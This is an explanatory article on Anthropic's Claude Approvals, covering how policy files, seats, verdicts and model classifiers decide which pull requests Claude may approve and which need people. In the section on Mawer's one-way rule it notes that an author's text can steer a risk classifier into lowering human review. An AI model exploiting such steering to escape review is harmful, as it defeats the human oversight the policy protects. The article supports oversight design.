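# Approval policies in Anthropic's Claude Ship: which pull requests Claude may approve and which need a person

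## Pull requests, reviews and the three agents of Claude Ship

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents that work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software team's code on GitHub. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched it on 23 November 2026. Code Review looks for bugs in a proposed change, PR Steward fixes the problems that reviewers and automated tests find, and Claude Approvals applies the team's policy on how many people must approve each kind of change. The policy can also list changes that Claude may approve itself.

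An approval on GitHub has usually come from a colleague who had read, or at least skimmed, the change. The significance of letting a model give some of those approvals depends on what an approval does on GitHub, which is less than the word suggests.

### From a branch to a merge

A repository holds a project's files and their history. Each repository on GitHub has a default branch, the main line of the code, which teams rarely edit directly. To change something, a developer starts a new branch, in effect a parallel copy, edits the files there and saves the edits as commits, which doesn't change the default branch. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the new branch into the default one and shows the differences between them line by line on one page.

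*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a small documentation fix at Anthropic. The documentation for the company's Analytics API, an interface for retrieving usage data, had confused a customer by implying that an Admin key could fetch data for the Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, whether a fix was already under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found nothing serious enough to hold it back. A human documentation reviewer and Claude Approvals then both approved it, and it was merged into the default branch by the end of the evening.

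Both programs and people give feedback on an open pull request. Programs report theirs as checks, which show a result such as pass or fail beside the latest commit. Most checks come from continuous integration (CI), the automated tests and builds that run on a pull request. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that CI for the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code), tests on several platforms, and the build.

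A reviewer on GitHub can comment, request changes or approve. GitHub can count an approving review towards the approvals a branch requires. Authors can't approve their own pull requests.

GitHub branch rules, also called branch protection, determine whether reviews and checks can block a merge. These repository settings specify the conditions a change must meet before it can enter a given branch. An administrator might require one or two approving reviews, and can also make particular checks required, so that GitHub blocks the merge until they pass. Without such rules, GitHub marks a failed test with a red cross but still allows the merge.

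Many repositories also contain a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns paths to people or teams. If the file assigns `billing/` to the payments team, GitHub requests a review from that team whenever a pull request changes anything in that directory, and a branch rule can require approval from a team member. Because CODEOWNERS assigns reviewers by path alone, a corrected typo in a billing comment goes to the same people as a rewritten refund calculation.

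Finally, someone with write access merges the pull request. If auto-merge is on, GitHub merges it as soon as the change meets the branch rules. A merge queue adds another round of testing, because two changes that each pass alone can still break something together. The Claude Code team's queue reruns the checks on the latest main branch with the new change applied.

### Approving a change is not merging it

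An approving review records that a reviewer accepts a change, but it does not merge the change into the target branch. Merging needs approval only if a branch rule requires it. An approved pull request can therefore stay open because a test fails, and in a repository with no branch rules, a developer can merge a change that nobody has approved.

The same holds when Claude is the reviewer. According to *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the agent, Claude leaves a check on the pull request, a comment with its reasons and, where the policy allows, an approving review. None of these merges the pull request. The check blocks a merge only if an administrator has made it required, and GitHub counts the approving review only where a branch rule requires approvals.

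Suppose a repository requires one approval and passing tests, and its policy lets Claude approve corrections to documentation. A developer opens such a correction, the tests pass, Claude approves it, and the developer merges it without anyone else having read it. The same policy file would have a different effect under other branch rules. The developer would still need a colleague's approval if the rules required two, and if there were no branch rules, Claude's approval would make no difference because the developer could merge without it.

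When only people approved pull requests, a branch rule requiring one approval ensured that a person had approved. Whoever sets the branch rules can easily overlook that this is no longer guaranteed. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson for developers, warns that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the total, so a team that wants a person's approval should require review from code owners.

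### What each agent does

In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) splits the work on an open pull request into finding issues, addressing them and deciding whether the change can merge. Claude Ship has one agent for each of these three tasks.

Code Review looks for bugs in pull requests. Several agents read the change in parallel against the rest of the codebase, each looking for a different class of bug, and a verification step removes false alarms before the findings appear on the pull request. The findings neither approve nor block the pull request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review's check always ends with a neutral result, even when it has found a serious bug. Code Review is generally available.

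PR Steward, which is in public beta, fixes pull requests by pushing commits that deal with failing checks, review comments and merge conflicts (edits on two branches that Git, the version-control system, can't combine by itself). After every push, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes it as designed not to approve or merge pull requests.

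Claude Approvals, also in public beta, applies the team's policy to the decision. It reads the policy file from the default branch, finds the rules that apply to the change, takes the strictest and counts the approvals so far. The title of its check shows what is missing, for example "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". Anthropic likens the agent to a smarter CODEOWNERS file. The comparison is fair in that both tie people to paths, but a policy can also make the number of people depend on the size or apparent risk of a change. It can also let Claude give the approval, which is a bigger step than the comparison implies.

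A developer can try part of Claude Ship alone by typing `/ship` in the latest version of Claude Code. The command opens a pull request, reviews it and keeps working on feedback for up to seven days. Osmani explains that it runs in the developer's own session and works before an administrator has turned on any of the three agents. The agents run in Anthropic's cloud by default and cover a whole team's pull requests.

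### Who can use it

Claude Ship is open to organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Approvals works on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud. According to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026), a German report on the launch, PR Steward also runs on connected installations of GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies host themselves. The report adds that Anthropic does not mention GitLab, a rival platform.

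Some compliance settings shut an organisation out. Claude Approvals is not available with:

- Zero Data Retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the organisation's prompts or Claude's answers
- the HIPAA configuration, for health data that US law protects
- customer-managed encryption keys, where the customer controls the keys to its stored data

Organisations with FERPA settings (FERPA is the US law on student records) or Access Transparency settings can't start Approvals either. Cloud companies use the name "Access Transparency" for logs of their own staff's access to customer data. KIberblick points out that this excludes the very teams that insist on such settings for data protection.

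### A change of position since March

Eight months earlier, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (9 March 2026) introduced Code Review as a research preview. The new agent would not approve pull requests, which Anthropic said was "still a human call".

The statement is still true in a narrow sense, because Code Review doesn't approve any pull requests today. But the reason given for that limit was that the decision to approve belonged to people. Since November, customers have been able to write a policy that lets Claude make that decision for some changes, with people deciding once, in advance, which changes those are.

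Anthropic argues that teams need Claude Ship because agents now write code faster than teams can review it. In March, the company had already called review a bottleneck and reported that many pull requests were skimmed instead of read closely. It responded then with an automated reviewer that read the code thoroughly, so that human reviewers could keep up. By November, it also wanted to reduce how often a person had to approve a change. In the launch post, Anthropic acknowledges that most teams want a person to approve every change, but argues that this is easy to keep up with only while people write every line. Its stated goal is for teams to ship code as fast as they write it.

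Anthropic's engineers had moved in this direction before Claude Ship came out. Wang's October account describes a classifier, a model that judges how risky a change is. It decides whether the change needs zero, one or two people. Changes to some paths always need a person. Wang treats asking whether a human has read the code as an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with the change and which check, human or automated, is the right one to catch it.

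Anthropic faces real pressure, as changes to its main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering the March launch, described a similar bottleneck at many other organisations. However, Anthropic is a main source of evidence for the problem and also sells a product to address it, and its volume is unusually high. A team with forty pull requests a week has much less need for the product.

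It is also unclear whether Anthropic was first. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship automates the final stage of the software development pipeline*, called automatic approval under a team's own policy unprecedented, but KIberblick reports that GitHub introduced approvals by Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in September. AI approval of pull requests was therefore not new, though the policy file may be.

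### Approval policies and session permissions

Claude Code also has permission settings, which govern what the agent may do while working for a developer and when it has to ask first. These settings are older than Claude Ship and easy to confuse with its approval rules, partly because both can sit in a repository's `.claude` folder.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how this works in Manual mode, where the developer answers the prompts. Claude Code can read files in its working folder without asking, but it has to ask before editing most files or running most shell commands. To run a project's tests, for instance, it shows the command `npm test` and waits. The developer can allow the command once, allow it from then on, or refuse. Many prompts also include an option to switch to auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer.

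An approval policy doesn't affect any of that. It applies once a pull request exists and covers the finished change, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Individual developers can adjust their own permission settings, but the policy in force is the one on the default branch, and it is the same for everyone who opens a pull request there. A developer may have approved every edit in a session and still need two colleagues to approve the result. Likewise, a policy that lets Claude approve documentation fixes doesn't let Claude Code run any additional commands on a developer's laptop.

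## The rules, verdicts and seats in a policy file

A team writes its approval policy in `.claude/approvals.yml`, a text file kept in the repository beside the code. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*, Mawer (2026) finds this file more interesting than Claude's ability to approve pull requests. To write it, a team has to decide which people should review which changes. Mawer thinks most teams have never done that, because their whole review policy is a GitHub setting that requires one approval.

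The file is in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Most lines give a field's name and value, a dash starts a new item in a list, and indentation shows which lines belong together.

### A policy with one rule

The following policy is an example from Anthropic's documentation, with the `purpose` line reworded:

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Every change needs two people. Claude gives no approval."
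    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The line beginning with `#` is a comment for human readers and has no effect. `version: 1` gives the version of the policy format, presumably so that Anthropic can change the format later without breaking older files. With `mode: observe`, the check on each pull request shows what the policy would decide, but Claude doesn't approve anything. A team changes the value to `enforce` when it wants the decisions to take effect. `version` and `mode` apply to the whole file.

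`rules:` begins the list of rules. This policy has only one, but a longer policy would have a separate entry for each kind of change the team wants to treat differently.

`purpose` records why the rule exists. In the example it only restates the verdict, and a team would do better to give the reason. A colleague who later considers relaxing the rule will learn more from "We can't recover money from a wrong refund" than from "billing needs two people".

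`paths` lists patterns for the files that the rule matches, inside square brackets. The pattern `**` matches every file in every folder. A pattern such as `billing/**` would match only the files in the billing folder and its subfolders.

The two parts of `verdict` set what the rule requires. `claude: comments` means Claude doesn't approve the change. `seats: 2` means the change needs two people, one of whom can be its author.

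Adding a policy can stop Code Review from running automatically, so this rule includes `advisory: [claude/code_review]` to keep it running on these files. According to ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a Chinese-language article on observe mode, the line belongs in a rule that has a verdict and matches the files. A rule can also have a condition based on facts about the pull request or a classifier's answer, but this one has none, so it applies to every change.

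Suppose the team switches this policy to `enforce`, and a developer with write access to the repository opens a pull request. As the author, she fills one of the two places, so a colleague's approval is enough to satisfy the policy. For a developer's own changes, this is the same requirement as a GitHub branch rule with one required approval, which many teams already have. The example is therefore an easy policy to start with, even though "two people" sounds stricter than "one approval".

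### Which copy of the file applies

Because Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, a new or edited policy takes effect only when someone merges it there.

KBY Technologies (2026), in *Claude Ship: AI Pull Request Approvals, What Teams Should Check*, advises teams to make sure that a developer can't loosen the policy in the same pull request that the policy then approves. If a developer edits the file on her own branch so that Claude may approve everything, Approvals still judges her pull request by the unedited copy on the default branch. Mawer notes that the policy file is also one of a few files for which Approvals always requires a person.

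A developer can still get a looser rule merged first and benefit from it in later pull requests. Whoever approves a policy edit is in effect agreeing to many changes that nobody has written yet. Such an edit therefore deserves more attention than its size suggests, even if it only changes `seats: 2` to `seats: 1`.

A team can set different rules for different branches, because a condition can depend on which branch a pull request targets. For example, a team might require more people for changes to a release branch than for changes to an experimental one. Both sets of rules would still be in the copy of the file on the default branch.

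### Approves, comments and blocks

The `claude` part of a verdict has three possible values: `approves`, `comments` and `blocks`.

With `claude: approves`, Claude can post an approving review, which appears on the pull request under the account name `claude[bot]`.

Anthropic warns that a rule with `claude: approves` does not start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Unless the team adds a condition that requires Code Review to pass, Claude's approval may show only that the policy allows Claude to approve that kind of change. A colleague who sees a green tick from `claude[bot]` can't tell from the tick alone whether the code was reviewed.

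With `claude: comments`, Claude doesn't approve the pull request, but the check and the comment with Claude's reasons still appear. Any approving review that GitHub requires has to come from someone else. The value's name is slightly misleading, since Claude also posts this comment when it approves.

`claude: blocks` appears from its name to be the strictest value. It at least prevents Claude from approving, because Claude approves only where every applicable rule has `claude: approves`. It presumably also keeps the check from passing, which would suit files that developers shouldn't edit by hand, such as generated code. But a failing check stops a merge only if an administrator has made it required on GitHub. A team that wants to rely on `blocks` should first try it on a harmless pull request and see whether a person's approval lifts the block.

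Only people fill seats, so Claude's approval doesn't fill one under any of the three values. Each of the two parts of a verdict affects a separate count. Approvals compares the number of people involved with the number of seats, while GitHub compares the number of approving reviews with the number its branch rules require. Claude's review can add only to GitHub's count.

In a repository whose branch rules require one approval, a policy rule might set `seats: 1`. A developer with write access who opens a pull request fills that seat as its author. A colleague still has to give the required approval if the verdict has `claude: comments`. If it has `claude: approves`, Claude's review can supply that approval, so no colleague is needed. The number of seats is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from `seats` alone how much human review its policy requires.

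### Who fills a seat

A seat is a place that a person must fill before a change satisfies the policy. A person can fill one by approving the pull request. Mawer explains that someone with write access who opens a pull request also counts towards its seats. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, so this is the only way they can fill a seat.

People used to GitHub's own setting can easily misread the number of seats, because GitHub counts approving reviews and never includes the author. For a developer's own pull request, `seats: 2` matches one required approval on GitHub, and `seats: 1` matches none. If a team is used to requiring one approval and so writes `seats: 1`, its policy no longer requires a second person, which the team probably didn't intend.

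The effect also depends on whether a person or a bot opened the pull request:

| Setting | A person with write access opens the pull request | A bot opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| `seats: 0` | Nobody else has to look | No person has to look |
| `seats: 1` | Nobody else has to look | One person has to approve |
| `seats: 2` | One other person has to approve | Two people have to approve |

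Anthropic states that with `seats: 1`, nobody else has to look at a developer's change, and that with `seats: 0`, a bot's change can merge without any person looking at it. The table's entries for a bot's change with one or two seats follow from the definition, because a bot is not a person and so doesn't fill a seat by writing the change. The table covers only what the policy requires, and GitHub's branch rules may require more.

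`seats: 0` and `seats: 1` have the same effect on a developer's own change, but they differ when a bot opens the pull request. For example, if a bot updates the project's dependencies (the outside libraries that the code relies on), `seats: 1` makes each update wait for a person's approval, while `seats: 0` lets it through with no person involved. A team that tested its policy only on pull requests from its own developers would see no difference, and might choose `seats: 0` because it looked tidier.

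Mawer's condition about write access matters most for open-source projects, where strangers can propose changes but can't merge them. If authors fill a seat only when they have write access, a stranger's pull request leaves all its seats open, as a bot's does, so one with `seats: 1` would need one approval. This is sensible because the maintainers have no particular reason to trust the stranger's judgment of their own code.

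Coding agents make the author's seat harder to interpret. When a developer asks Claude Code to write a change and open the pull request from her own session, the pull request normally appears under her GitHub account. She counts as the author and fills a seat, whether she studied every line or glanced at the summary. The seat shows who is answerable for the change, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has read the change than it was when authors usually typed the code themselves.

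The same request can have a different effect if the agent has its own account. If Approvals treats the agent as a bot, the person who asked for the change doesn't automatically fill a seat, and `seats: 1` requires someone to approve. So two pull requests with identical code could need different numbers of approvals because the developer used a different tool for each. A team that works with several agents should open a trial pull request with each of them to see what the check reports.

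### Asking for a particular person

Who approves a change often matters more than how many people do. Two approvals from developers who have never worked on payments provide little assurance about a change to how refunds work. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Ship, a policy can make riskier changes wait for people the team names, and a team can choose whether the author counts. Leaving the setting for the author's seat unchanged has the effect shown in the table.

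For most pull requests, `seats: 2` already brings in someone other than the author, because the author can fill only one seat. It is less reliable when two developers have worked on the same branch. One opens the pull request and fills a seat as its author. The other, who wrote half the code, can fill the second seat by approving it on GitHub, because GitHub bars only the person who opened the pull request. Both seats are then filled by people who wrote the code.

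A rule that requires a person who isn't an author addresses this problem directly. Anthropic points teams to such a rule in its guidance on merges without human review. It is better when the team wants an independent reader, but a plain number of seats is enough when the team mainly wants more than one person to know about the change.

A rule that names individual people can hold up changes. If only one engineer can approve changes to the billing code, those changes wait whenever she is on holiday, and nobody can approve the ones she writes if the rule excludes authors. CODEOWNERS files have the same problem, and teams usually deal with it by naming a group.

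### When several rules apply

Most policies will have more than one rule, and a pull request often changes files that several of them match. Approvals then finds every matching rule and takes the strictest verdict. More seats are stricter than fewer, and `comments` is stricter than `approves`. Claude approves only if every matching rule allows it, so a single matching rule with `claude: comments` prevents Claude from approving the pull request.

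When a change matches several rules, it needs the largest number of seats that any one of them requires, not the sum. If one rule requires one person and another requires two, the change needs two people. If one rule is stricter about Claude and another is stricter about people, presumably both restrictions apply. A change that matches one rule with `claude: comments` and `seats: 1` and another with `claude: approves` and `seats: 2` would then need two people and get no approval from Claude.

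Rules that specify who must approve are harder to rank by strictness than rules that specify a number. If one rule requires a reviewer from the payments team and another requires one from security, neither is stricter, and the team will presumably want both reviewers. Such a combination is worth testing in observe mode before anyone depends on it.

When a change matches several rules in an approval policy, the strictest verdict applies. This differs from CODEOWNERS, where the last pattern that matches a file decides who owns it, so a team can write a general line at the top and exceptions below. Suppose a team wants two people on everything except documentation, and writes one rule with `seats: 2` for `**` and another with `seats: 1` for `docs/**`. A change to the documentation matches both patterns, so it still needs two people and the documentation rule has no effect.

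With paths alone, the team would have to reverse the policy, setting a low requirement for every file and adding stricter rules for the folders that need them. This works, but a forgotten folder then gets the low requirement, which for code that handles money or passwords is clearly a worse mistake than the excess scrutiny it would get under a strict general rule.

Rules can instead carry conditions, in fields called `if` and `override`, that raise or lower a requirement. Mawer describes a starter policy from Anthropic that lowers the requirement for a change to `seats: 1` and `claude: approves` whenever Code Review passes.

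Taking the strictest verdict also makes a policy easier to maintain. If a team uses only paths and verdicts, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a new rule can add requirements but can't remove any. A reviewer checking such an addition only needs to ask whether it will slow people down. Deleted rules, narrower patterns and lower numbers need a more careful look, because they can let through changes that used to wait.

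### A change to billing code and a text file

The following policy, written here as an illustration, has a general rule for every file and a stricter rule for billing:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Routine changes shouldn't wait for a colleague."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
  - purpose: "We can't recover money from a wrong refund."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
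    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

The general rule keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is looser than most teams should want because it lets Claude approve almost anything without a Code Review.

A developer with write access opens a pull request that changes two files. She corrects the partial refund calculation in `billing/refunds.py` and fixes a spelling mistake in `notes.txt`.

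The general rule matches both files. The billing rule matches only `billing/refunds.py`, but a rule applies to the pull request if it matches any file, so both rules apply. The general rule would let Claude approve and requires one person, while the billing rule does not let Claude approve and requires two people. The billing rule is stricter on both points, so the verdict for the whole pull request is `claude: comments` with `seats: 2`.

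The developer fills one seat as the author, which leaves one open. Claude posts a comment with the reasons but no approving review. The check's title would be "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)", which is also the sample title in Anthropic's documentation. "Any person" fits because the billing rule doesn't name anyone. The fraction most likely means that one of two seats is full, but it could also count open seats, since one is open. In observe mode, the title would start with "(observe mode)".

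Once a colleague approves, both seats are full and the change satisfies the policy. The colleague's review also satisfies a branch rule that requires one approval. If the rule requires two, the pull request still has to wait for another approval on GitHub.

The spelling correction had to wait for a colleague only because it shares a pull request with the refund code. If the developer had put it in a separate pull request, only the general rule would have applied. She would have filled the single seat herself, Claude could have approved, and in a repository that requires one approval she could have merged it without another person reviewing it. The policy gives developers a reason to keep unrelated changes apart, which reviewers generally prefer.

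If a bot had opened the original pull request, it would have filled neither seat, and two people would have had to approve.

A more worrying case is a change that affects refunds without touching the billing folder. Suppose the refund code uses a shared file, `lib/currency.py`, to round amounts to the nearest cent. A developer who changes the rounding affects every refund the company pays, but her pull request matches only the general rule. She fills the one seat as the author, so Claude may approve. Patterns match only a file's location, and a change often affects code elsewhere. The team could add `lib/currency.py` to the paths in the billing rule, but only if someone knows that refunds depend on it.

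## Conditions based on facts and on a model's judgment

The billing rule misses the change to `lib/currency.py` because a pattern can match only a file's location. A team can cover such cases by adding a condition to a rule. According to Anthropic, a condition can use facts about the pull request, such as how many lines changed, or a classifier, which is a question that a model answers about the change. For example, a team could require a second person for every change of more than 300 lines, or for every change that a model judges to affect refunds, whichever folder the files are in.

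A fact is accurate but may have little to do with how risky the change is, while a classifier can assess the risk directly but may be wrong.

### Facts about the pull request

Mawer names three of the facts a condition can use. `pr/diff_lines` is the size of the change in lines, `pr/authors` identifies the pull request's authors, and `pr/base` is the branch it targets. Anthropic describes the authorship fact as who opened the pull request, but the plural in `pr/authors` may mean it also covers people who add commits later. A team should test this before writing a rule that depends on it.

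Rules based on facts are predictable. A developer can work out whether her change will need a person's approval before she opens the pull request, and a colleague reading the same policy will reach the same conclusion.

Limits on the number of changed lines are also crude, because turning off a permission check may take one line, while a harmless update to generated code may take two thousand. A limit also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. That usually makes review easier, but if every piece stays under the limit, it's possible that nobody except the author looks at the whole change.

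### Classifiers

A policy can use Code Review's result as a classifier's answer. Mawer gives the condition as `claude/code_review = pass`. Code Review ranks its findings as Important, Nit (a minor point) or Pre-existing (a problem that predates the change), so a pass presumably means that it found nothing important. The pass can't simply be the result of Code Review's check on GitHub, because that check is always neutral. A team can confirm what a pass means with a trial pull request that contains a known bug.

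Teams can also define their own classifiers, and ryanvale explains that a model then answers the team's question about each change. The wording matters because a question like "Is this change risky?" leaves the model to decide what counts as a risk, and two engineers might disagree about whether it answered correctly. "Does this change affect who can log in, or how long they stay logged in?" is narrower, and a person can check the answer by reading the code.

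Rewording a question can change the policy's decisions as much as editing a rule can, so Approvals always requires a person when a pull request changes the `.claude/classifiers/` folder. According to ryanvale, that person can be the author, so a team that wants a colleague to look at such edits has to write a rule that requires it.

Classifiers also cost money because they run a model. Using Code Review's result in a condition can add to what a team already pays for reviews. If `claude/code_review` appears only under `advisory`, with no review level set, reviews follow the team's existing settings. But ryanvale warns that using it in an `if` condition can start a paid review when the pull request opens and again after every push.

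### `if` and `override`

A rule can have a condition in a field called `if` or `override`. Their names suggest that `if` decides whether the rule applies, while `override` replaces the rule's verdict when its condition holds.

The choice between them matters because the strictest verdict applies. Suppose a team's general rule requires two people for every file. Adding a rule with an `if` that requires only one person when Code Review passes would have no effect, because the two-person rule would still apply.

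To lower the requirement, the team has to change the general rule. An `override` could reduce the general rule's two seats to one after a pass. The starter policy that Mawer describes has this effect. Raising a requirement is simpler because any additional rule with an `if` can do it.

A team should also consider what happens when there is no answer, perhaps because a review failed to start. The rule "Two people, or one if Code Review passes" should still require two. The similar-sounding rule "One person, or two if Code Review finds a problem" could require only one for a change that nothing has reviewed. The first rule is safer unless the team knows that Approvals waits for the answer.

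### Why tests need their own required check

Conditions can't use CI results, so a team can't write a rule that lets Claude approve only when the tests pass, and the policy doesn't prevent Claude from approving a change whose tests are failing. Osmani describes the merge decision as one that a team sets in its branch protections and, if it adopts one, its policy file. Anthropic advises keeping CI as its own required check in GitHub, which puts the test requirement in the branch protections.

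If an administrator makes both the tests and the Claude Approvals check required, GitHub blocks the merge until both pass, whichever finishes first. GitHub could already block a merge on a failing test before Claude Ship existed, so a condition that did the same would add little for most purposes.

But a team can't make the number of reviewers depend on a test. Suppose a company has a slow simulation of its payment system and would accept one reviewer when the simulation passes and two when it hasn't run. If the simulation is a required check, every change has to wait for it. If it isn't required, its result doesn't change how many people must approve.

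A policy can include the condition `claude/code_review = pass`, but ryanvale cautions that using Code Review in a policy doesn't mean that CI has passed. For instance, Code Review might find nothing wrong with a change that fails to build on Windows. A team that stopped requiring its tests because it mistook this condition for a test result would lose a protection it needs.

### One person for test fixtures

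In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a change to test fixtures can need only one person's approval once Code Review passes. Fixtures are sample data that tests use, such as an invented invoice and the total it should produce.

Suppose a team requires two people for a change to fixtures until Code Review passes it, and Claude only comments. A developer with write access opens a pull request that adds three sample invoices. She counts as one person because she is the author, so the policy still requires a colleague. Once Code Review passes the change, the policy requires only one person, and she already meets that requirement.

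"One person" here means the author alone, but the same pull request from a bot would need someone's approval. If GitHub's branch rules require an approval, the author still needs one from a colleague, unless the team also lets Claude approve after a pass.

Fixtures may not be a safe place to start, even though customers never see them, because they help determine which mistakes the tests can catch. If a developer changes the expected refund in a fixture from $19.99 to $20.99 so that a failing test will pass, the tests will accept the wrong refund from then on. The Code Review agent may not notice. Its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, described it during its research preview as looking for logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and subtle regressions. A fixture with the wrong total may contain none of these, since the mistake is in what the company owes the customer.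 Someone from the payments team would be more likely to see it, so fixtures that record amounts of money may deserve the same rule as billing code.

### An extra person for login code

A classifier can also raise a requirement. Suppose a team's general rule requires one person and a stricter rule requires two for the `auth/` folder, which holds most of the login code. The setting for how long users stay logged in is in `config/defaults.py`, along with dozens of unrelated settings, so the stricter rule doesn't cover it. A classifier that detects changes to login behavior could require two people for a pull request that changes that setting.

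A developer changes how long users stay logged in from 30 minutes to 30 days because customers have complained about logging in so often. Based on file paths alone, her change needs one person, and she counts as that person. But the team also has a classifier that checks whether a change affects who can log in or how long they stay logged in. It flags her change, so a rule with that condition raises the requirement to two people. A colleague now has to look at the change, and may point out that 30 days is too long on a shared computer.

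If the model wrongly flags a change to the colour of the login button, a colleague spends a minute reviewing a harmless pull request. If it misses the change to the 30-day setting, that change gets the same review it would have had without the classifier.

That last point holds only while the rule for `auth/` stays in the policy. If the team later deletes the rule because the classifier seems to cover the same code, a wrong "no" from the classifier would remove a reviewer the rule used to guarantee.

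### Mawer's one-way rule

Mawer argues that teams should let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. By this standard, the login rule is acceptable, but the fixture rule isn't because it relies on Code Review's pass, which is itself a model's judgment. Mawer would let Claude approve changes only on narrow, low-risk paths and only under rules based on facts.

When a classifier wrongly adds a reviewer, the team loses a little time and knows about it straight away. If it wrongly removes one, a defect that the reviewer would have caught can reach the default branch, where it can be expensive and may stay hidden for months.

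Mawer's other premise is that the person who wants the change merged can influence the classifier's answer. Anthropic also warns that text from a pull request's author "can steer a classifier's answer", and that this can reduce the pull request's approval requirements. The author may do this unintentionally. If classifiers can only add reviewers, a wrong answer can at worst leave the change with the requirement that the paths and facts already set.

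False alarms can make review less careful as well as take up reviewers' time. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week, five of which affect login, and its classifier flags all five but also wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. It flags about fifteen in total, and roughly two-thirds of those are false alarms. Reviewers who keep getting false alarms may start approving flagged pull requests without reading them, and then the extra approval no longer protects the five that affect login.

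Whether a classifier adds or removes a reviewer also depends on how many the policy requires by default. One policy might require one human reviewer and add a second when a classifier judges the change risky. Another might require two and drop to one when the same classifier judges the change routine. If the classifier gives the same answers, both policies require the same number of people for every change, and a misled classifier does the same harm under both, but Mawer's rule allows only the first.

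The team is protected by the requirement that remains when every classifier gives its most lenient answer. Mawer's rule is useful because it requires the team to choose that minimum without relying on a model. But if the team sets the minimum at `seats: 1`, so that the author is enough, it can follow the rule exactly and still merge many changes that no second person has seen.

As a less restrictive remedy, Anthropic's documentation recommends requiring a person for important paths in a rule that doesn't use a classifier. Because the strictest verdict applies, no classifier elsewhere in the policy can lower that requirement. The billing rule in the earlier example works this way, since it requires two people whatever Code Review finds. Classifiers can still reduce the requirement for other files.

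This remedy works only if the team knows which paths matter. `lib/currency.py` would have no such protection until someone realised that refunds depend on it. Mawer's rule covers forgotten files better, as long as the team's minimum for ordinary code includes a person other than the author.

The main objection to Mawer's rule is that it gives up much of the time automatic approval could save. Paths and line counts can identify some routine changes, such as edits to a documentation folder, but many others are in the same files as important code. If a model's answer can never reduce the approval requirement, a corrected typo in a billing comment needs approval from the same people as a rewritten refund calculation, as it does under CODEOWNERS.

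By contrast, the Claude Code team at Anthropic lets its risk classifier exempt some changes from human review. Wang describes the team's goal as the minimum human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that the team later undoes). Mawer acknowledges the benefits and cites the team's figures: merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share of them that were reverted fell by over 40%. These figures are evidence against the idea that less human review must lead to more bad merges. However, they don't isolate the classifier's effect, because the team also relies on extensive automated review and testing that many other teams lack.

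A team that is new to Claude Approvals doesn't yet know how often its classifiers are wrong, so Mawer's rule is a sensible place to start. The team can then check what reviewers found in the changes where a lenient answer would have removed a reviewer. If reviewers found nothing worth fixing in several hundred documentation and fixture changes, the team could reasonably let a classifier lower the requirement for those kinds of change. If they found a few serious bugs, the team would have a good reason to keep the rule.

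### Other ways to set approval rules

Teams can also control approvals with GitHub's CODEOWNERS file and approval counts, with Palantir's *policy-bot*, a GitHub app from the data-analysis company, or with the Copilot approvals that GitHub introduced in September. They differ mainly in what they can take into account:

| Arrangement | What the approval requirement can depend on | Test results | A model's judgment |
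|---|---|---|---|
| CODEOWNERS and approval counts | Paths and the target branch | Separate required check | None in the rules themselves |
| policy-bot | Paths, authors, branches, size, labels and more | A rule can read them | None built in |
| Copilot approvals | Paths where Copilot may approve | Separate required check | Copilot's own review |
| Claude Approvals | Paths, facts and classifiers' answers | Separate required check | Code Review and the team's own questions |

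CODEOWNERS is the simplest way to require a particular team's approval for a folder. The approval count sets a minimum number of approving reviews for a branch. Under both settings, a small change to a file needs the same approval as a large one, and a bot's change needs the same approval as a colleague's. The count applies to the whole branch, so a team can't use these settings to require two approvals for billing and none for documentation.

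policy-bot is much closer to Claude Approvals. A team writes rules in a file called `.policy.yml`, and the app reports the result as a status check that an administrator can make required. The rules can depend on which files changed, who opened the pull request or contributed commits, which branches it involves, how many lines it adds or deletes, its title and its labels. They can require approvals from named people, teams or organisations.

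Unlike Claude Approvals, policy-bot can read the results of other checks. Its `has_successful_status` condition is met when the checks a team lists have succeeded on the latest commit. The company with the slow payment simulation could therefore require one reviewer when the simulation passes and two otherwise.

policy-bot also lets a team combine rules with "and" and "or", which makes exceptions easier to write. In Palantir's own example, a change needs approval from the developer tools team, or no approval at all if it touches only staging files (files for a test version of a service). The exception applies only if every changed file is in the staging folder, so a change that also edits other code still needs the team. With Claude Approvals, a general rule for every file would override a looser rule for staging unless the team added a condition.

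*policy.yml*, a policy Palantir has used for one of its projects, includes several such alternatives. It accepts approval from one administrator who hasn't contributed to the pull request, or from two administrators. It also has separate options for changes that touch only the changelog and for routine updates by Excavator, Palantir's update bot. The choice between one independent administrator and any two would be hard to express in a system that always applies the strictest rule.

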